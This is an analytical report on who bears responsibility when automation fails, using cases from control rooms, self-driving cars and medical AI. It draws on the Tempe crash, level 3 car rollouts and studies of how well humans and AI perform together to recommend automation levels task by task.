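The Convention on Nuclear Safety assigns prime responsibility for a nuclear plant's safety in advance to the company that holds its licence. Nuclear law calls this company the "operator", but this report uses that word for the person on duty. Many countries also belong to the Paris or Vienna conventions on nuclear liability, under which victims can claim compensation for nuclear damage only from the licence holder and don't have to prove fault. If a supplier's control software contributed to an accident, the supplier would normally owe the victims nothing. The licence holder could recover its money only if a written contract allowed it or if someone had caused the damage on purpose.

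Victims know whom to claim from, and the company can't use its software or staff as an excuse. But suppliers have less to lose from a bad product, so the licence holder has to test what it buys. The rule covers only liability, so a shift supervisor in a nuclear control room can still face discipline or lose a personal licence for mistakes that an AI system made more likely.

### Can it be fair to blame the operator?

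Even where the law makes a company pay, people usually want to know whose fault it was. The case for sparing the operator rests on two conditions for blame that go back to Aristotle:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control to prevent it.
2. They must also have known what was happening, or have been at fault for not knowing.
3. An operator in a level 3 arrangement may lack control, because the machine acts first and may leave too little time.
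4. The same operator may lack knowledge, because they have been out of the loop or because the instruments are wrong.
5. So blaming the operator may be unjust, even when the operator had the task.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is qualified by "may", so responsibility depends on the case. Most disputes will be about the second half of premise 2. On the night of the stuck valve, the operator did not know that the chlorine was low and had a good reason for not knowing. The operator with the film didn't know either, but that was the result of their own choice. In cases like the second, philosophers trace the blame back to an earlier moment when the person had control, as with a drunk driver who can no longer steer.

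The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks people often skip this analysis. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, the part that crushes in a collision to protect the driver. As the nearest human, the operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light only showed whether the system was sending the signal to open it. Early accounts stressed operator error, although the light was misleading. Elish also discusses the crash of Air France 447, in which the pilots did make mistakes.

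Elish's cases show that misplaced blame happens, but not how often. A researcher looking for accidents in which the public blamed the operator too much will find some, but could also find accidents in which a company hid an operator's carelessness. The idea of a crumple zone is most useful as a warning before anything has gone wrong. A company creates one, intentionally or not, when its duty table gives the operator a task that matters only when everything else has failed, and no means of doing it well.

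We think operators take on obligations when they accept the job. They choose to run a water works, the job comes with training, pay and a written list of duties, and other people rely on them to do it. If accepting a role created no obligations, nobody could depend on surgeons or pilots. But people can only bind themselves to what they are able to do. An operator can promise to take a sample every four hours and to keep films out of the control room, but not to stay fully alert for 12 hours, because decades of vigilance research show that people can't. The acceptance also has to be informed. An operator whose supplier demonstrated only the adviser's successes has not agreed to catch errors they have never seen.

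### Meaningful human control

If the operator often isn't to blame, perhaps nobody is. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a learning machine may behave in ways its makers could not predict and its users cannot control, so neither group meets the conditions for blame.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) answer with a design requirement. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* takes its central phrase from debates about weapons and sets two conditions:

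- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: for any outcome, there is at least one person, in the design or the use of the system, who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

Neither condition requires a human to operate the controls directly. An adviser that keeps recommending the usual dose when its sensor has jammed fails the tracking condition, because it no longer responds to the state of the water. It still fails if a human clicks "accept" on each recommendation. The tracing condition is not met if the supplier understands the model, the manager signs for it and the operator uses it, but none of them both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for the result.

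A company can easily satisfy the tracing condition on paper by writing down a name. The condition requires only one suitable person, who may be an engineer or a director, so it doesn't justify naming the operator. At the water works, the operator rarely knows how the adviser was tested.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and had a duty to monitor the road and step in if needed. Her role was closer to that of a control room operator than to that of a driver in a level 3 car, who may look away.

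The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. Each change made it discard her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but waited one second before responding, because Uber had added a delay to prevent needless hard braking. The audible alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

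Vasquez was looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash, and looked up about one second before impact. The investigators found that a television show was streaming on her phone. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

The National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber. The company had assessed its risks poorly, rarely checked recordings of its operators, and had no adequate way to counter their complacency. A few months earlier, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations. The board added that Herzberg, who had drugs in her system, had crossed outside a crosswalk,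 and that Arizona had not supervised the testing enough.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

We think this is only partly a moral crumple zone. Vasquez's lawyers said she was listening to the show and looking at work messages on another device, but if the investigators were right, she broke a rule that anyone could have kept, so there is a real basis for blaming her that is missing for the operator with the stuck valve. The unequal consequences do fit Elish's description. The same investigation faulted the operator and the company, but only the operator was convicted of a crime. This is partly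 because it is easier to prove negligence by one person with a phone than a crime by a company whose failure consists of many small decisions. An operator who put the phone away but lost concentration after two hours could also have hit Herzberg, and the company's part in that crash would have been the same.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Jurors and managers have to judge such cases, and experiments suggest that they tend to focus on the human. For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues had people read about fatal crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. In some stories the human drove and the machine could intervene, and in others the machine drove and the human could intervene. If only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. If both made a mistake, people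 blamed the human more than the machine. Most plant accidents that involve an inattentive operator and a wrong recommendation would be cases where both made a mistake.

People may blame a driver even when they don't think the driver could have done better. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues asked whether the public considers how automation reduces a driver's ability to respond. Participants recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash, but still put most of the blame on the driver instead of the car or its manufacturer.

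How people judge someone who receives advice also depends on whether that person followed it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults stories about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. When the AI recommended the standard treatment, the doctor seemed more reasonable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting it in favour of the standard one did not similarly make the doctor seem more reasonable.

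In a later experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025), *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, participants were given stories about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too.

These results support Allan Tucker's point that experts may find it safer to agree with an AI than to overrule it. However, the participants read a few paragraphs and answered questions, whereas a real jury hears experts for days, and a good lawyer would explain how automation affects attention.

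### What a fair allocation needs

A company can't control what jurors think, but it can avoid giving operators duties they lack the authority to carry out. An operator with a duty to keep unsafe water out of the town must be allowed to close the outlet at 4 a.m. without asking anyone, and must know that nobody will punish a reasonable false alarm. Article 26's requirement of "authority" supports this. If the company wants to reserve a decision for a manager, the manager should also have the duty and be reachable at night.

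The operator also needs enough time. In the invented example of the failed filter, a full takeover took 21 minutes, but dirty water reached the tank in 20. If an operator does everything properly and is still a minute late, the person who approved that time budget is at fault, not the operator.

To judge an individual, managers can use the psychologist James Reason's substitution test, in which they consider whether a competent colleague in the same situation would have done any better. Operators' results on the planted errors help them decide. If good operators at a plant miss four in ten planted errors, missing one error is no evidence of negligence. Ten misses in a row by the same person would need an explanation, which could be carelessness but also poor training or a run of hard shifts.

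Responsibility cannot be settled afterwards without records. Ji Xuehong, who heads a research centre on the car industry, says in *《道交法修订草案》首次明确“自动驾驶激活状态下违法由车企处理* (刘, 2026) that the harder problem is proving what state a car was in during the last seconds. Ji wants rules requiring tamper-proof records of whether the system was active and when the driver took over, and would put more of the burden of proof on the party with more information, usually the manufacturer. Legal scholars quoted in *热点回应丨自动驾驶写入法律意味着什么* (崔, 2026) expect the Chinese draft to push companies to keep fuller logs anyway, since they would need them to defend themselves.

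Germany already requires level 3 cars to store the time and position of each change of control, each takeover request and each technical fault. This shows who had control. It doesn't show what the driver could see, which matters just as much to whether they should have known. A log for the water works has to cover both:

| Question after a failure | Record that answers it |
| --- | --- |
| Who controlled this valve at the time? | Every change of control, for each piece of equipment |
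| What did the adviser recommend, and why? | The recommendation, the readings behind it and the software version |
| What could the operator see? | The values and alarms on each screen, including shelved alarms |
| What else was the operator doing? | Other alarms, phone calls and manual work |
| What was the operator allowed to do? | The duty table and operating limits in force that day |

All the clocks have to agree, or an investigator can't tell whether the alarm came before or after the operator's action. Someone other than the supplier and the shift manager should hold a copy of the log, because both may have an interest in what it contains.

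Such detailed logs also let a company watch its staff minute by minute. Operators who expect their bosses to search the log for small faults will try to look busy, so the company should agree with them in advance on who may read it and for what purpose. Uber had the opposite problem in Tempe, where it rarely looked at recordings from the cameras inside its cars before someone was killed. If a company reviewed a sample every month, from good shifts as well as bad ones, it would notice an overloaded operator while there is still time to hire a second. Operators should also be able to read their own entries and add what the system missed, such as a knock at the door during an alarm.

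## Choosing between level 3 and other levels

If good operators keep appearing overloaded or inattentive in the logs, the company may have chosen the wrong level of automation. Critics of level 3 would expect this. They think that at the middle levels, the machine is reliable enough that people stop watching it, but they still have to step in when it fails.

### The argument against the middle

1. The better the automation works, the less the operator attends to it.
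2. The less the operator attends, the worse the rescue when the automation fails.
3. With less automation, the operator stays involved. With more, the machine needs no rescue.
4. So the middle level may be less safe than the levels on either side of it.

Attention often falls when automation works well, but not always. In the 1993 complacency experiments, people with no other task caught nearly every failure, and the licensed nuclear operators in Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment became more aware with more automation. In a level 3 car, though, attention falls by design, because the driver is allowed to watch a film.

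Driving studies provide good evidence that inattention makes people worse at taking over from automation. Drivers whose eyes had been closed took over more slowly than alert ones. The evidence for control rooms is much weaker, and researchers still dispute whether more automation there makes failures harder to recover from.

The third premise is the weakest. A level 2 car also drives well most of the time, so its driver's attention is likely to drift too. That driver has to notice problems without a takeover request. If the argument is right, it counts at least as much against level 2 cars as against level 3 cars. It also counts against any "level 3" control room whose operator has a duty to monitor. A fully automated plant can still have a fault it can't correct, with nobody there to help.

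A middle level of automation is worse than other levels when it leads to more failures. The number of failures is the number of abnormal events multiplied by the fraction that nobody corrects.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Abnormal events a year | Share not rescued | Failures a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less automation | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| Middle level, operator must act at once | 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
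| Middle level, fallback holds the process steady | 20 | 3% | 0.6 |
| Full automation, nobody on duty | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |

Moving from a lower level of automation to a middle level cuts the number of abnormal events to a fifth. If the operator must act at once, the share of those events that the operator fails to rescue rises tenfold, so total failures double. If the fallback gives the operator time to understand the situation, that share only triples, and the middle level becomes the safest.

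So the argument holds only if the machine has no fallback that can keep the system stable, or if the time budget is too short for someone who wasn't paying attention to take over. Both are true of some systems. A plant can check whether either applies to its own equipment, and estimate the figures in the table from its logs and takeover drills.

### The argument for it

Level 3 takes over routine work that people do badly when they have to do it for hours. The operator at the invented water works couldn't switch every pump by hand and also take samples on time. Level 3 also keeps a person available for situations nobody programmed the system to handle, such as a phone call about a chemical spill upstream. Removing the operator would leave nobody to take that call, though Bainbridge would object that the operator gets little practice at such cases.

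Supporters also see level 3 as a way to gain experience before automating more. In Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026), Zheng Yali of SAE-China, a Chinese society of automotive engineers, argues that level 3 cars collect data on rare situations, give lawmakers practice with liability and get drivers used to handing over control. The technology company Huawei agrees that carmakers can't skip level 3, while the carmaker XPENG and the software company DeepRoute want to go straight to level 4.

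Zheng's point about lawmakers seems sound, since China has been writing its rules alongside its first level 3 trials. The point about data is weaker, because level 2 cars, which are far more common, can also record rare situations. According to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026), 70.5% of new passenger cars in China had level 2 functions by July 2026. Getting drivers used to handing over control could also make them complacent.

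The case for gaining experience is stronger in a plant, where engineers can review every recommendation. Suppose 10 of the 40 recommendations per shift at the invented water works are pump schedules. If 300 in a row are correct, which takes 15 days, the true error rate under the conditions of that period is probably below 1%. The company could then let the machine apply such schedules without approval.

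### Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdraw

Two of the best-known level 3 systems have left the market. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for its Drive Pilot in late 2021 and brought it to the United States in 2023, where it worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. Drivers paid for the hardware plus $2,500 a year, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes had ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the car's laser sensors, and the revised S-Class of January 2026 came without Drive Pilot.

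Within weeks, BMW also dropped level 3, removing it from the facelifted 7 Series that spring. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* describes the system as a €6,000 option that worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h. heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make level 3 profitable, but that BMW would pursue it if a viable business model emerged.

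These withdrawals suggest that few people will pay €6,000 for a system that works mainly in traffic jams. S&P Global, a market research company, concluded that the early systems worked technically but made no commercial sense. The withdrawals don't show whether the systems were safe. Fortune (2021) reported that BMW cited safety concerns when it postponed level 3 for another model, but that was before BMW had sold any level 3 cars.

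Both companies now promote advanced level 2 systems, which are cheaper and work in more places. BMW's costs €1,450 in the iX3 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, provided they keep watching the road. Drivers must therefore monitor again, which people do poorly over long periods. The argument against intermediate levels of automation therefore gives no reason to consider the move to level 2 safer.

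Mercedes seems to have moved further from level 3 during the year. WardsAuto had reported that the company was working on a future level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. In November, Mercedes technology chief Jörg Burzer said the company planned to skip level 3 and go to level 4, with mass production after 2030, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026).

### China licenses level 3 cars

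China approved its first two level 3 models for public roads in December 2025. Xinhua's *China grants first Level-3 autonomous driving vehicle permits* reports that a Changan saloon may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congestion on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox saloon at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing. Wu (2025) writes in *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* that neither car may change lanes in this mode. Changan started with 46 cars.

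These limits are about as narrow as the ones that made the German systems hard to sell. China's approvals therefore show that officials support level 3, but not that drivers want it.

The Arcfox fleet had covered more than 150,000 km by mid-October 2026, which is far too little to judge its safety. In the United States, one person dies on the roads for roughly every 130 million km driven, so even a fleet ten times as dangerous as average would probably have had no fatal crashes over that distance.

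China's new mandatory standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary for European companies, the main requirement is that the system be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. Manufacturers must pass independent tests and a review of their safety management, and submit documents describing how the system works, its risks and how they have reduced them.

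Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, quote Cui Dongshu of the China Passenger Car Association, who expects the standard to discourage carmakers from treating customers as test subjects. Cui's point usefully limits Zheng's argument, since collecting experience from level 3 drivers is acceptable only if the car is safe enough before they buy it.

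More approvals and models are on the way. In October, the industry ministry said a second round of pilot approvals was under way. Changan's general manager expects mass production of level 3 cars in 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026). Volkswagen, which obtained a permit in October to test level 3 cars in Hefei, is aiming for the second half of 2027, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). On 2 December, BYD announced a permit to test level 3 at up to 120 km/h. One of its executives has said sales could start in 2028, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026).

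### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Keeping a person in charge of decisions makes most sense if the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

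The average combines two opposite effects. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI alone was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. A plausible reason is that whichever performed better alone in these experiments was also better at judging when to follow the other.

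Later studies mostly fit this pattern. In the trials of physicians described earlier, those who used a language model did not clearly beat the model alone. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap among the public, in a study where 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people without them, partly because users left out important details when they described the symptoms.

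*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used a formula to combine diagnoses that physicians and language models had made separately. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, largely because people and models made different mistakes. The physicians did not see the AI's answers before giving their own, so their errors stayed independent.

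The models in all these studies are outdated. Newer ones are much stronger, so it is probably more common now for the AI to outperform the person, and therefore for the person's involvement to lower average accuracy.

At the invented water works, the adviser is right more often than an operator working alone, so we would expect from the meta-analysis that the two together do worse than the adviser alone. But average accuracy counts a wasteful pump schedule and a dangerous chlorine dose as equal mistakes. An operator who slightly lowers the average can still be worth having if they catch the dangerous mistakes, and a hand sample gives them evidence that the adviser lacks. This is a reason to choose the automation level separately for each task.

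### Five questions for each task

| Question | What to do if the answer is no |
| --- | --- |
| Is there a safe fallback? | Redesign: add a second controller with its own sensors. If that is impossible, automate less, so that the operator is already in control when something fails |
| Does the takeover fit into the time budget? | Automate more: let the machine make the first response. Or redesign the process to gain time, for example with a larger tank |
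| Can a person check the advice? | Redesign: add an independent reading. If there is none, automate less and let the operator decide without advice. Automate more only if mistakes are cheap and easy to undo |
| Are abnormal events frequent enough to keep skills alive? | Automate less for part of the shift, and add simulator drills |
| Does the operator have the authority to act? | Redesign the job: grant the authority, or give the duty to someone who has it |

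If a process has neither a safe fallback nor enough time, and a failure would be unacceptable, no level suits it, and Bainbridge's advice not to build it applies.

A "no" to the question about skills is easy to miss, because a plant can have regular faults while each operator rarely sees one. Suppose a filter fails four times a year and five operators share the shifts. Each operator then handles a failure about once every 15 months. With a drill every three months, each would handle almost five failures a year, real or simulated.

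The answers for three workplaces look like this:

| Question | Water works (invented) | Level 3 car on a motorway | Hospital reading room, breast screening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe fallback? | Yes, for eight hours; no for a jammed chlorine sensor | Yes in a traffic jam, less clearly at 120 km/h | Yes, the scan waits for a radiologist |
| Time budget? | No for a failed filter | Yes, if the car handles sudden hazards itself | Yes, usually days |
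| Checkable advice? | Yes, with a second meter or hand sample | The driver takes over and has no advice to check | Yes, by reading the image first |
| Enough practice? | No | Yes for driving, no for takeovers | Partly |
| Authority? | Yes, if the duty table grants it | Yes | Yes |

No single level suits the whole of the invented water works. The company should automate more of the response to a filter failure by installing the automatic diversion, because the operator takes too long to take over. It could also stop requiring approval for pump schedules once the adviser has a good record and the software limits how far each schedule can go. At 10 schedules a shift and 4 minutes each, that would free 40 minutes. Chlorine dosing needs a redesign, with a second sensor of a different type. The operator should still choose between river and wells. Everything else fits level 3, provided the operators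 get their drills.

Level 3 suits traffic jams well because the car is moving slowly and can stop in its lane if the driver doesn't respond. When a reporter for Good Morning America tried Drive Pilot, the car flashed red lights, beeped louder and tugged the seat belt, and the reporter had 10 seconds to take over. Stopping in the lane would be much more dangerous at 120 km/h, the speed of BYD's tests.

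A fast level 3 car therefore has to be able to reach the roadside by itself. China's new standard requires this, according to the industry researcher Ji Xuehong, quoted in 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026). A carmaker that can't provide this should limit the system to low speeds or sell a level 2 system that checks whether the driver is watching the road. Drivers still practise ordinary driving on other roads, but hardly any practise taking over from the system, so a short drill when they collect the car would be sensible.

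Radiologists have plenty of time in breast screening and can look at the same image as the AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women screened in Germany. The AI labelled clearly normal scans as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted them to look again, so they made their initial decision before seeing the warning.

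Radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't correct for. The study also didn't test the AI alone.

A hospital might want to automate more by letting the AI clear normal scans without a radiologist reading them. This would save a lot of work, but a cancer the AI missed would stay hidden until symptoms appeared or the woman had her next screening. The hospital should therefore have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans. Radiologists also need regular test sets of known cases to stay in practice, because at about 6 cancers per 1,000 women, one who reads 5,000 screening scans a year sees only about 30.

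The same room needs a different arrangement for a suspected brain bleed, because time is short and waiting is not a safe fallback. The AI can move the scan to the top of the queue without asking anyone. If it is wrong, another patient waits a few minutes longer, and a radiologist still reads every scan.
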